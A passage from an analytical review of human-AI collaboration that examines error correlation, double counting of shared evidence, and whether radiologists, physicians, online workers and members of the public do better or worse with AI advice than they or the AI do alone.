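This exceeds the human's own d_H² by (d_M − ρd_H)² / (1 − ρ²). When the machine is the weaker party, its contribution therefore vanishes if the correlation equals the ratio of the two discriminations. A machine with 90 per cent of the human's discrimination adds something until the correlation reaches 0.9, but one with 40 per cent adds nothing at a correlation of 0.4. (Beyond that point it becomes useful again, because its scores mostly reveal the noise in the human's, which the model can subtract.)

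Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" differently, to mean that a human-machine pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. The accuracy gap matters more under this definition, because adding a second strong machine to the first may help more than adding a much weaker human. For two humans whose noise has a correlation of ρ_HH, Clemen and Winkler's formula gives a squared discrimination of 2d_H² / (1 + ρ_HH), and the formula for two machines has the same form.

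They tested this on distorted photographs of animals and everyday objects, using 145 people and several image-recognition programs from the 2010s. The correlations were roughly 0.33 between human and machine, 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two machines. With those values, the formulas imply that the machine's discrimination must be between 79 and 139 per cent of the human's. On a yes-or-no question, a person who is right 75 per cent of the time would need a machine that is right 70 to 83 per cent of the time. If the human's and the machine's noise were uncorrelated, that range would widen to 63 to 95 per cent.

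Newer models' mistakes also seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people's. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. These figures are based on whether answers were right or wrong, not on underlying scores, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a limit on correlation alone, but contradicts itself about what that limit is. For two parties with 75 per cent accuracy, its formula gives 2.25, although no correlation can exceed 1, and its summary puts the limit at about 0.75.

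Correlated errors are a greater problem for someone who does not know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a forecaster who can compare many of the AI's answers with their own but has few true outcomes to check them against. The forecaster wants a rule that can improve on their own judgment and is certain not to make it worse. If the forecaster's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the AI's, knowing that the AI's answers track the truth to some minimum degree is enough for the forecaster to safely give them a little weight.

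If the errors are positively correlated, the AI's guaranteed link to the truth has to outweigh the shared error. The condition is

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the human's estimates that is noise)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two parties' errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's answers and the truth. If noise makes up a fifth of the variance in an expert's estimates, γ has to be less than a fifth of δ. A good expert therefore has little room to use an unfamiliar AI safely, even one that would help. An ideal user, who knows how reliable the AI is, faces no such limit.

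In forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.22 between people's errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian changed the correlation to −0.34 and made the cautious combination slightly more accurate, although the model's own forecasts got worse. On a second set of forecasts, about real-world events, the correlation was 0.96. But people's squared error on that set was 0.51, about twice what they would have got by always answering 50 per cent, so the correlation may be weak evidence about ordinary forecasting.

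### How error correlation differs from overlap

Error correlation is a property of two parties' answers, while overlap is a property of the evidence behind them. In the cue model of Amin and colleagues, the error correlation is λ√(τ_A/τ_H), where λ is the overlap. The appraiser with 4 cues and the AI with 9, of which they share 3, have an overlap of one third and an error correlation of one half. If the AI had 36 cues and they still shared only 3, the overlap would be one twelfth and the error correlation one quarter.

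Outside that model, two parties can have correlated errors without sharing any evidence. Suppose half of the photographs are easy and half are hard, and a dermatologist and a program are each right on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 65 per cent of the hard ones. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 6.25 per cent of all the photographs. Each is right on 80 per cent overall, so if their errors were fully independent, both would be wrong on only 4 per cent. The error correlation is 0.14, and it comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two halves.

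Two parties can also make different errors from the same evidence. Hemmer and colleagues distinguish differences in information from differences in capability, meaning how each party processes the information it has. A dermatologist and a program that see the same photograph have the same information, but the program may detect faint colour changes that the dermatologist misses, while the dermatologist may recognize a smudge on the lens.

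A hospital therefore cannot tell from a high error correlation alone what to change. If the doctors and the program rely on the same clues, a program trained on different evidence might help. If both struggle with blurred photographs, the hospital may gain more from a better camera.

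## Experiments on how people weigh an AI's advice against their own evidence

Amin and colleagues assume that people overlook shared evidence, and they cite two experiments in support, one with students who estimated quantities and one with radiologists who read chest X-rays. Kong and colleagues use the answers of online workers who consulted a chatbot to estimate how aware they were of the overlap and how much they trusted the AI. Many people in these studies counted the shared evidence twice, but the radiologists and the online workers also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it should get according to the models.

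### Double counting in the laboratory

Enke and Zimmermann asked subjects in Bonn, mostly students, to guess the number of items in an imaginary container, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three messages giving the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could work out the other three estimates with simple arithmetic.

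In one round the estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who ignores the overlap and averages these numbers gets 9.88. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The two groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds.

The true number in that round was 10, so the double counters happened to come closer. On average, double counting doesn't push guesses in either direction, but it makes them less reliable. Averaging the four messages gives A's estimate five times the weight of any other, which raises the expected squared error by 75 per cent. This is far above the maximum of 12.5 per cent for someone with a single AI, because A's estimate affects all four messages. Subjects who saw the overlapping messages earned about 2.70 euros less than the others, almost half of the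 average payment for accuracy.

The instructions explained how the messages worked, and subjects had to calculate some examples correctly before they could start.

Enke and Zimmermann score each guess from 0, for someone who removes the overlap completely, to 1, for someone who simply averages the messages. The median score in their online appendix is 0.68 for the overlapping messages and 0.05 for the separate estimates, so about half of the scores in the overlapping group were at least two thirds of the way to complete double counting. Most subjects were close to one extreme or the other, so an average level of awareness of the overlap would describe few of them well.

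The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Two replications changed the procedure slightly, and each had fewer than 50 people in the overlapping condition. Their median scores were 0.24 and 0.39.

### What makes people notice the overlap

Tripling the payment made subjects spend longer on each guess but didn't reduce double counting. Subjects with better school grades and intelligence test scores double counted less.

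In a simpler task, with two computers and one message that gave the average of A and B, the problem disappeared and the median score was zero. This is weak evidence that subjects understood the overlap, because the message was already the best guess and they only had to copy it. When Enke and Zimmermann added two redundant messages but left the right answer on the screen, the average score rose by 0.34.

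Drawing attention to the overlap also helped. Another group received overlapping messages in some rounds and separate estimates in others, and learned before each round which kind to expect. This lowered the average score from 0.54 to 0.29, although nobody told the subjects how to do the arithmetic. A hint to think carefully about how the messages worked had a similar effect. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the calculation but don't notice that they need to.

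A doctor with one program has only two sources to combine, as in the simple version of the task, but has no diagram of what the program used and cannot recover its new evidence by undoing an average. A warning about shared evidence might therefore make doctors more cautious without helping them judge how far to adjust. They may not learn this from experience either, since subjects in a related trading experiment improved little, if at all, even though they learned the true value after every round.

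### Radiologists with a program's predictions

The radiology experiment is much closer to real work. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues first reported it in a 2023 working paper, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The figures here come from their August 2026 version.

In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists reviewed the cases of 324 past patients. For each patient, a radiologist looked at a chest X-ray, estimated the probability of various abnormalities and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predictions, or both. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray and gives a probability for each abnormality.

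Radiologists are expensive to hire and vary widely in skill, so every participant worked both with and without the AI. The experiment used three designs:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients once each, with a different set of 15 in each of the four conditions.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget earlier ones.
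- 35 radiologists read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it.

Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who saw the X-ray and the clinical history. A radiologist who spotted something the specialists missed would count as wrong. The main results stayed the same under other standards, including one that kept only the cases where the specialists' opinion was clear.

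CheXpert's predictions matched the specialists' assessments better than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw these predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and CheXpert's fell by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. Clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, reduced their average error by 4 per cent.

The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave an abnormality a probability below 20 per cent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. The AI also improved the performance of radiologists who had been unsure, and worsened that of radiologists who had been confident that an abnormality was absent. Overall, 48 per cent of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

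### Why people who underweight an AI can still do worse

Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain these losses. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is to underweight the AI never makes a worse decision with it than without it, judged by what an ideal user would do. For example, if an ideal user would raise the probability of disease from 20 to 60 per cent after seeing the AI's prediction, a cautious radiologist who raises it only to 35 still ends up closer to 60 than without the AI.

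Treating an AI's advice as independent evidence can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease. After studying an X-ray, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50 per cent, while the program's estimate is 30 per cent. If both estimates rest on the same features of the X-ray, the program's lower figure is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. But a radiologist who treats the program's figure as independent evidence will take it as a further sign of disease, because 30 per cent is three times the usual rate. Giving that supposed evidence full weight raises the radiologist's estimate from 50 to 79 per cent.

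To measure both mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues used the two designs in which a radiologist read the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted the equation

log-odds with the AI = b × (log-odds the AI should add) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

An ideal user has b = d = 1 and works out the first term after allowing for what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one version in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, and two in which they allow for their own reading of the X-ray. The independent version fitted far better, with a misfit score of 3.3 against 32.2 and 29.3. In that version, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own 0.88. The radiologist in the example would go from 50 to 59 per cent, a smaller mistake than going to 79 but still in the wrong direction.

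The raw data contain the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities than radiologists who didn't, whereas an ideal user would have given lower ones.

Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether fear of lawsuits might make radiologists willing to raise a probability but never lower it. Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation, because radiologists did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent.

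The fitted model predicts the direction of the AI's effect correctly but underestimates its size. In the cases where it predicts that the AI should clearly help, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict (counted as 0 or 1) fell by 0.095, while the model predicts a fall of 0.018. Where it predicts harm, the gap rose by 0.042, while the model predicts a rise of 0.023. Radiologists must have been using the AI in some way that two constant weights do not capture. None of the three versions of the model describes a radiologist who is aware of only part of the overlap, and a version that did might fit better still.

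Before they started, the radiologists received figures on CheXpert's accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16 per cent said afterwards that they thought CheXpert was inaccurate. The researchers also offered some of the radiologists a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Neither the information nor the bonus was enough to make the radiologists weigh CheXpert's output correctly against their own evidence.

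### Online workers with chatbots

Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, a public record of an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, and each worked with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used the part in which workers answered alone, stated their confidence, and then answered again after consulting the chatbot. They excluded about a quarter of these cases because the chatbot never settled on an answer, which left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

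People's accuracy rose from 61.2 per cent when they worked alone to 82.4 per cent when they used a chatbot, a much larger gain than any in the radiology experiment. The table compares these human-chatbot teams with the chatbots alone on the same questions.

| Chatbot | AI alone | Team | Only the team right | Only the AI right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 85.1% | 51 cases | 89 cases |
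| Llama-3.1-8b | 78.7% | 79.5% | 74 cases | 66 cases |

GPT-4o's lead over its teams is statistically significant. The difference between Llama and its teams could easily be due to chance, so Kong and colleagues place that pairing on the boundary between automation and complementarity.

Both chatbots date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models, so these accuracies are a poor guide to what assistance achieves now. The workers' habits may be more lasting. After accounting for whether the worker's first answer and the chatbot's answer were right, Kong and colleagues found that workers were about as likely to end up with the right answer with either chatbot. About 93 per cent of the difference in gains came from how often each chatbot was right.

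### What the estimate of trust measures

Kong and colleagues estimate trust at 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). This is close to the weight of 0.26 for the radiologists, although the people, tasks and AIs were different. The closeness may be partly luck, because the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how Kong and colleagues treat questions that a chatbot always gets right or always gets wrong.

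Those questions make up most of the data. To measure the strength of a chatbot's evidence, Kong and colleagues counted how often it answered each question correctly in about 50 attempts. If it was always right, they set the probability of a correct answer to 99.5 per cent, or odds of 199 to 1. A worker with a trust of 0.285 treats these odds as 4.5 to 1.

But the workers saw only one conversation, not the 50 attempts, and at best they had a rough idea of how often the chatbot was right overall. GPT-4o's accuracy of 88.4 per cent corresponds to odds of 7.6 to 1 of being right, and Llama's 78.7 per cent to odds of 3.7 to 1. Someone who knew only those averages would treat the chatbot's answer much as the workers did. Some of what is classed as distrust in the model may therefore be the workers reasonably not knowing which questions the chatbot usually gets right.

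The choices workers made when they disagreed with GPT-4o are better evidence of distrust. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the chatbot's record on that question. The rule picked GPT-4o's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements, while the workers picked it in 70 per cent. Using the rule raised the team's simulated accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7 per cent, but copying GPT-4o every time would have done slightly better.

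With Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The workers had an advantage over the rule because they could read the chatbot's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad. A general campaign to make people trust AI more could remove that advantage.

### Whether the workers noticed the overlap

Kong and colleagues estimated overlap and awareness in two ways, and the results are far apart.

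| | First calculation | Second calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with GPT-4o | 0.478 | 0.071 |
| Overlap with Llama-3.1-8b | 0.365 | 0.127 |
| Trust | 0.285 | 0.254 |
| Awareness of the overlap | 0.315 | 1 |

The first calculation works backwards from the weights that workers gave to their own evidence and to the chatbot's. It cannot separate awareness from overlap, because the formulas for those weights contain only the product of the two. An awareness of 0.315 with overlaps of 0.478 and 0.365 fits exactly as well as full awareness with overlaps of 0.151 and 0.115. An overlap of 0.478 is also impossible given the capabilities that Kong and colleagues estimate, because it would require an error correlation of about 1.1 between the workers and GPT-4o.

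Kong and colleagues prefer the second calculation because it measures overlap more directly, from how closely the workers' success rate on each question follows the chatbot's. But the two rates could move together because some questions are hard for both people and chatbots, even if the two share no evidence. The calculation also describes the workers as a group, so it can't show what any one worker had in common with the chatbot.

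Kong and colleagues reject strict correlation neglect. Their main evidence is that the squared error of the first calculation becomes 141 times as large when they set awareness to zero. But doing so also removes the overlap from the formulas, leaving one number to adjust instead of three, so a much worse fit is unsurprising. A second test only just reaches significance (p = 0.048). They also cite their estimates of overlap, which are reliably above zero, but these are evidence that the overlap exists, not that workers notice it.

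Strict neglect is still unlikely to be true of everyone, since many of the students in Bonn corrected for the overlap completely. The online workers could have been aware of the overlap to almost any degree. If it is as small as the second calculation suggests, noticing it would have changed their answers little.

### Testing the thresholds

At a trust of 0.285, the model predicts impairment only if the overlap is above about 0.86 and the AI is weaker than the person. In ChatBench, even the doubtful estimate of the overlap, 0.478, is far below that threshold, and both chatbots were much more accurate than the workers. ChatBench therefore does not test the prediction that a weak, redundant AI makes people worse.

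It does allow a rough test of the automation threshold. Kong and colleagues estimate a capability of about 0.39 for the workers, 2.02 for GPT-4o and 1.64 for Llama. The table applies their formulas for strict neglect to these figures, with a trust of 0.285 and the overlaps from the second calculation.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Automation threshold, as a multiple of the workers' capability | 2.0 | 1.8 |
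| AI's capability, as a multiple of the workers' | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Predicted lead of the AI over the team | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Actual lead of the AI over the team | 3.3 points | −0.8 points |

Both chatbots are well past the threshold, so both should have beaten their teams by about 4 points. GPT-4o nearly did, but Llama did not. Assuming the workers were fully aware of the overlap makes the predicted leads smaller, but both chatbots are still predicted to beat their teams.

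These predictions are approximate. The model is for yes-or-no questions, while the workers chose among four answers, and Kong and colleagues warn that its accuracy formula does not match their data. For Llama working alone, the formula gives 82 per cent instead of the actual 78.7, an error almost as large as the lead it predicts.

The result for Llama fits the other evidence that workers could tell some of its good answers from its bad ones. The model assumes that workers discount good and bad answers equally, but a worker who rejects only the answers with visibly wrong reasoning loses much less. Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, so workers had more chances to do this.

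The radiology experiment found harm only in particular kinds of cases, whereas the thresholds are about average accuracy. To test the prediction of impairment, researchers would need an AI that is less accurate than its users and relies mostly on the same evidence as they do, and users who trust it more than the radiologists and online workers trusted theirs.

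## Experiments that score the person, the AI and the team

A study needs scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team to show which outcome occurred, because comparing only two of them rules out just three of the six possible rankings. A study with all three can still mislead if the scores are not comparable.

### What makes the three scores comparable

An experiment should score the person, the AI and the team on the same cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, tested a language model called RaDaR with 76 physicians, who each diagnosed five cases. Physicians with RaDaR and internet search were right 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for physicians with internet search alone. This is augmentation, but the trial had no arm for RaDaR alone. On other collections of cases,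 RaDaR's five best guesses included the correct disease between 43 and 84 per cent of the time. Because 49.4 falls within that range, we can't tell whether the physicians with RaDaR did better or worse than RaDaR would have done alone.

The measured gain also depends on what "human alone" means. The physicians in the RaDaR group scored 13.3 per cent before they had any help. RaDaR and search together added 36 percentage points to that score, but RaDaR added only 21 compared with search alone. The second figure is the relevant one for a hospital whose doctors already look things up.

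Recording a first answer before showing the advice gives the team a second look at every case, which the human alone never gets. A control group that answers twice without the AI would measure the effect of the second look. Recording a first answer may also make people reluctant to change it. Another option is to show the advice from the start. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) tested both orders and found large gains in accuracy with each. But the groups of doctors were small and separate, so the study is weak evidence about which order is better.

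Some experiments use a simulated AI, whose answers the researchers write in advance. They can set its accuracy, but they also choose which cases it gets wrong. If its mistakes fall on easy cases, doctors will catch more of them than they would with a real program.

The score of a program that reports probabilities depends on the threshold at which it classifies a lesion as malignant. Suppose that among 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, a program with a threshold of 50 per cent catches 80 cancers and raises 10 false alarms, for an accuracy of 85 per cent. A dermatologist using it catches 90 cancers and raises 14 false alarms, for an accuracy of 88 per cent. With a threshold of 40 per cent, however, the program alone might catch 92 cancers with the same 14 false alarms, for an accuracy of 89 per cent. An experiment that tests only one threshold can therefore show apparent complementarity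 when changing the threshold would also have produced the improvement. A language model's score can similarly depend on the wording of the prompt.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues reanalysed seven studies that recorded a doctor's first answer, the AI's answer and the doctor's final decision.

| Task | AI | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI scans | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | Augmentation, automation regime |
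| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | Augmentation, automation regime |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy videos | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | Augmentation, automation regime |
| Inflamed lesions in the small bowel | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | Augmentation, automation regime |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | Augmentation, complementarity |
| Colorectal lesions on video | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | Augmentation, complementarity |
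| Spinal fractures on X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | Augmentation, complementarity |

In all seven studies, the doctors did better on average with the AI than without it, so none is a case of impairment. Even when doctors do better on average, they can do worse on particular kinds of cases, as they did in the radiology experiment. In four of the studies, the AI alone got more answers right than the doctors did with its help.

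Some of these labels depend on small differences. In the small-bowel study, the AI beat the team by 21 correct answers out of 4,480. In the knee study, the team beat the unaided doctors by 15 correct answers out of 1,548. The gain on spinal X-rays is by far the largest, but that study used only 12 images, so each image accounts for about 8 percentage points of the AI's score.

The counts of reliance patterns also show roughly how much the second look contributed. In the colitis study, the final decisions included 70 more right answers than the first ones. Of that net gain, 37 came from cases where the first answer and the AI's answer were both right or both wrong. The AI's answer was no better than the doctor's in those cases, so the improvement may have come from looking again. In the colorectal study, such cases account for 72 of the 359 extra right answers. Without these gains, both teams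 would still have beaten the unaided doctors, but the colitis team's lead would have shrunk from 1.6 points to 0.8.

### The dominance trap

In all four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the doctors' bad overrides outnumbered their good ones. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to the "dominance trap", in which people rely so much on a strong AI that they don't correct its mistakes.

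The counts from those four studies suggest that doctors did not often give up right answers when the AI was wrong, which is evidence against that explanation. The next table shows how often doctors switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they kept a right answer when the AI was wrong.

| Task | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | AI alone beat the team |
|---|---|---|---|
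| Knee MRI | 16% | 91% | Yes |
| ECG | 41% | 86% | Yes |
| Bleeding risk | 37% | 85% | Yes |
| Small bowel | 34% | 85% | Yes |
| Colitis | 34% | 78% | No |
| Colorectal | 77% | 64% | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 90% | No |

When their first answer was right and the AI's advice was wrong, doctors in the first four studies rejected the advice at least 85 per cent of the time, more often than in the colitis and colorectal studies. They did worse than the AI because they also rejected most of its correct advice. On knee scans, they sided with the AI in only 13 per cent of disagreements. This looks more like the low trust of the radiologists and online workers than like relying on the AI too much.

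Doctors in the small-bowel and colitis studies treated the AI's advice in much the same way, but those in the small-bowel study did worse than the AI and those in the colitis study did better. The main difference was that, when the doctor and the AI disagreed, the doctor's first answer was right 43 per cent of the time in the small-bowel study and 55 per cent in the colitis study. The AI's accuracy can therefore change the outcome even when people treat its advice the same way.

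Complementarity is also possible with a strong AI. If the doctors in the first four studies had accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice as often as those in the colorectal study did, and had behaved as before when they and the AI agreed, all four teams would have beaten the AI, by between 0.4 and 4.3 percentage points. Doctors might not achieve those rates with a different AI, because the colorectal study used a real program whose mistakes may have been easier to recognize.

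In the seven studies, complementarity occurred only where the doctors were more accurate than the AI, but the studies don't establish why. They differ in specialty, doctors and cases, and the only two real AIs were among the weaker ones. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a controlled validation.

Researchers could test the dominance trap properly with a simulated AI. They could show two groups of similar doctors the same cases, giving one group an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time and the other an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the dominance trap is real, the doctors with the better AI will reject a smaller share of its mistakes. For a fair comparison, both versions would have to make some of the same mistakes, and the researchers would count only those.

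### Physicians with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that scored physicians without AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 alone, and physicians using GPT-4. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training.

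The median score was 76 per cent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not show whether GPT-4's help made the physicians slightly better, slightly worse or neither. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also notes that the interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone did best, with a median score of 92 per cent.

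GPT-4 had some advantages over the physicians who used it. Goh and colleagues refined its prompt in advance, while the physicians wrote their own without training. The researchers suggested that poor prompting might explain the gap between GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it, but did not test this. The scoring may also have helped GPT-4, because it can write long, thorough answers quickly. A correct final diagnosis earned 2 points, while listing the findings for and against three possible diagnoses earned up to 12. The score for GPT-4 alone came from only three runs through the cases.

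Later trials with GPT-4 found clearer benefits. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials, reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* then tested a version of GPT-4 that Everett and colleagues had built to collaborate with doctors. Some physicians saw its opinion before giving their own and others saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Poor interaction may therefore explain why the physicians in the first trial gained so little, but improving it did not produce clear complementarity.

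*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated after the trial) reports the 2026 trial with the strongest model. In it, 101 generalist physicians each worked on six cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. They used conventional resources for two cases, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and could use anything for the other two. They wrote a plan for each patient, and an automated grader compared it with a list of possible actions that specialists had rated as helpful or harmful. The final score penalized plans for leaving out helpful actions and for including harmful ones, with more weight on errors that could cause severe harm.

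Physicians scored higher with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources (augmentation), but lower than the leading models scored alone on the same 100 cases (the automation regime). Some physicians who were offered the AI never used it. Those who did averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it and often left out its good recommendations.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them to their own plans. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's recommendations in those conversations, so even this simple rule would have made use of what the physicians had to contribute. The rule works because a treatment plan can hold many actions, and because leaving out an important one was the most common severe error among the AI systems tested. It wouldn't work for a dermatologist who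 has to choose between "benign" and "malignant".

The scoring may have favoured the AI in two ways. Eight language models proposed the actions on the list, so a physician would probably have earned no credit for a good idea that none of the models had proposed. The grader also tended to count an action as missing if the plan only implied it, and experienced doctors often leave obvious steps unstated, especially in a short note to a colleague. These problems affect the comparison between physicians and the AI more than the one between physicians with and without its help, although assisted physicians may also have earned points by copying the AI's more explicit style.

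In the rare-disease trial, Chen and colleagues found that physicians made fewer wrong diagnoses with RaDaR than with search alone, but were less likely to doubt the ones they made. They reported high confidence in 65.9 per cent of their wrong diagnoses with RaDaR, compared with 27.1 per cent with search alone. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may skip the test that would have revealed the error, and a score based only on diagnostic accuracy does not measure that risk.

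### Members of the public with chatbots

The clearest case of impairment comes from a study of people without medical training. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

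When given the full written scenarios, the models alone named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47 per cent of the control group did.

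The AI alone therefore scored highest, people without the AI came second and the team came last, which is impairment in the automation regime. The people without the AI had a search engine, so the result does not imply that a chatbot is worse than no help at all. On the choice of care, the models alone were right 56.3 per cent of the time and chatbot users less than 44.2 per cent. The chatbot users did not differ significantly from the control group.

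The conversations broke down in two places. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69 per cent of them, compared with 95 per cent when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added to it later in only 7 of those. Second, users failed to name many of the relevant conditions that the chatbots had mentioned. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. Users named an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they did only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

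The first of these failures falls outside the theory of Amin and colleagues, in which the AI has the same evidence whether it works alone or with a person. In this experiment, the AI working alone received the whole scenario, while the AI in the team received only what its user typed. Even an ideal reader of the chatbot's answers could not have recovered a symptom that nobody had mentioned to it. A fair test of automation would have a chatbot interview the patient itself and then decide, and Bean and colleagues did not test this with real people.

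The scoring may also have widened the gap. An answer counted as right if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two.

When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than real users, and found different scenarios difficult. Replacing people with simulated users would therefore have given the wrong result, so a hospital that wants a score for the team has to test it with people.

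All three models date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at medicine. They may also be better at asking for missing details, which would address the first failure. But the models tested already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given the full scenario, so more medical knowledge alone would not have solved most of the problem.

### What a comparison without assisted doctors can settle

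Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared an AI system, MAI-DxO, with physicians but did not test physicians using it. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act like a panel of doctors. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 per cent, against 47 per cent for the physicians.

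The test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* is more demanding than diagnosing a case from a written summary. The physician or AI starts with a few lines about the patient and has to ask questions and order tests to learn more. A separate model has the rest of the case and reveals a finding only on request. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' experiment did not have to gather the information themselves when they worked alone.

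The AI outscored the physicians by 47 points on this test, but physicians working with the AI could still have come first, second or last, so the result does not establish automation. The size of the lead also does not predict how much physicians would gain from using the system. In Goh and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 scored far higher than the physicians, but those who used it improved little if at all. The chatbots were even further ahead of the public, but their users did worse than people with a search engine.

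The scores suggest how much room there is for complementarity. The AI missed 17 per cent of the hard cases. If the physicians' errors were independent of the AI's, they would have solved 36 per cent of those, or about 6 per cent of all cases. A team that always chose the right answer when either had it would then score 89 per cent. The same calculation also gives 89 per cent for the emergency cases. If physicians and the AI tend to fail on the same patients, this maximum is lower. Researchers could check this without another trial by counting how many of the cases the AI got wrong were solved by the physicians.

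The physicians in the study were generalists, who would normally refer the hardest of these patients to specialists, and specialists might solve more of the cases that the AI missed. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not measure what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a further study in a hospital. To identify the regime there, that study would have to score doctors with the system, doctors without it and the system alone on comparable patients.

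## Models and experiments on splitting the work case by case

A regime describes an average over many cases, so even when the AI alone does best on average, it can be the wrong choice for some cases. In this invented example, a program and some equally skilled dermatologists classify 200 photographs, and the table counts their correct answers.

| Photographs | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
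| 100 sharp | 82 | 97 | 89 |
| 60 slightly blurred | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| 40 badly blurred | 27 | 20 | 23 |
| All 200 | 151 | 161 | 159 |

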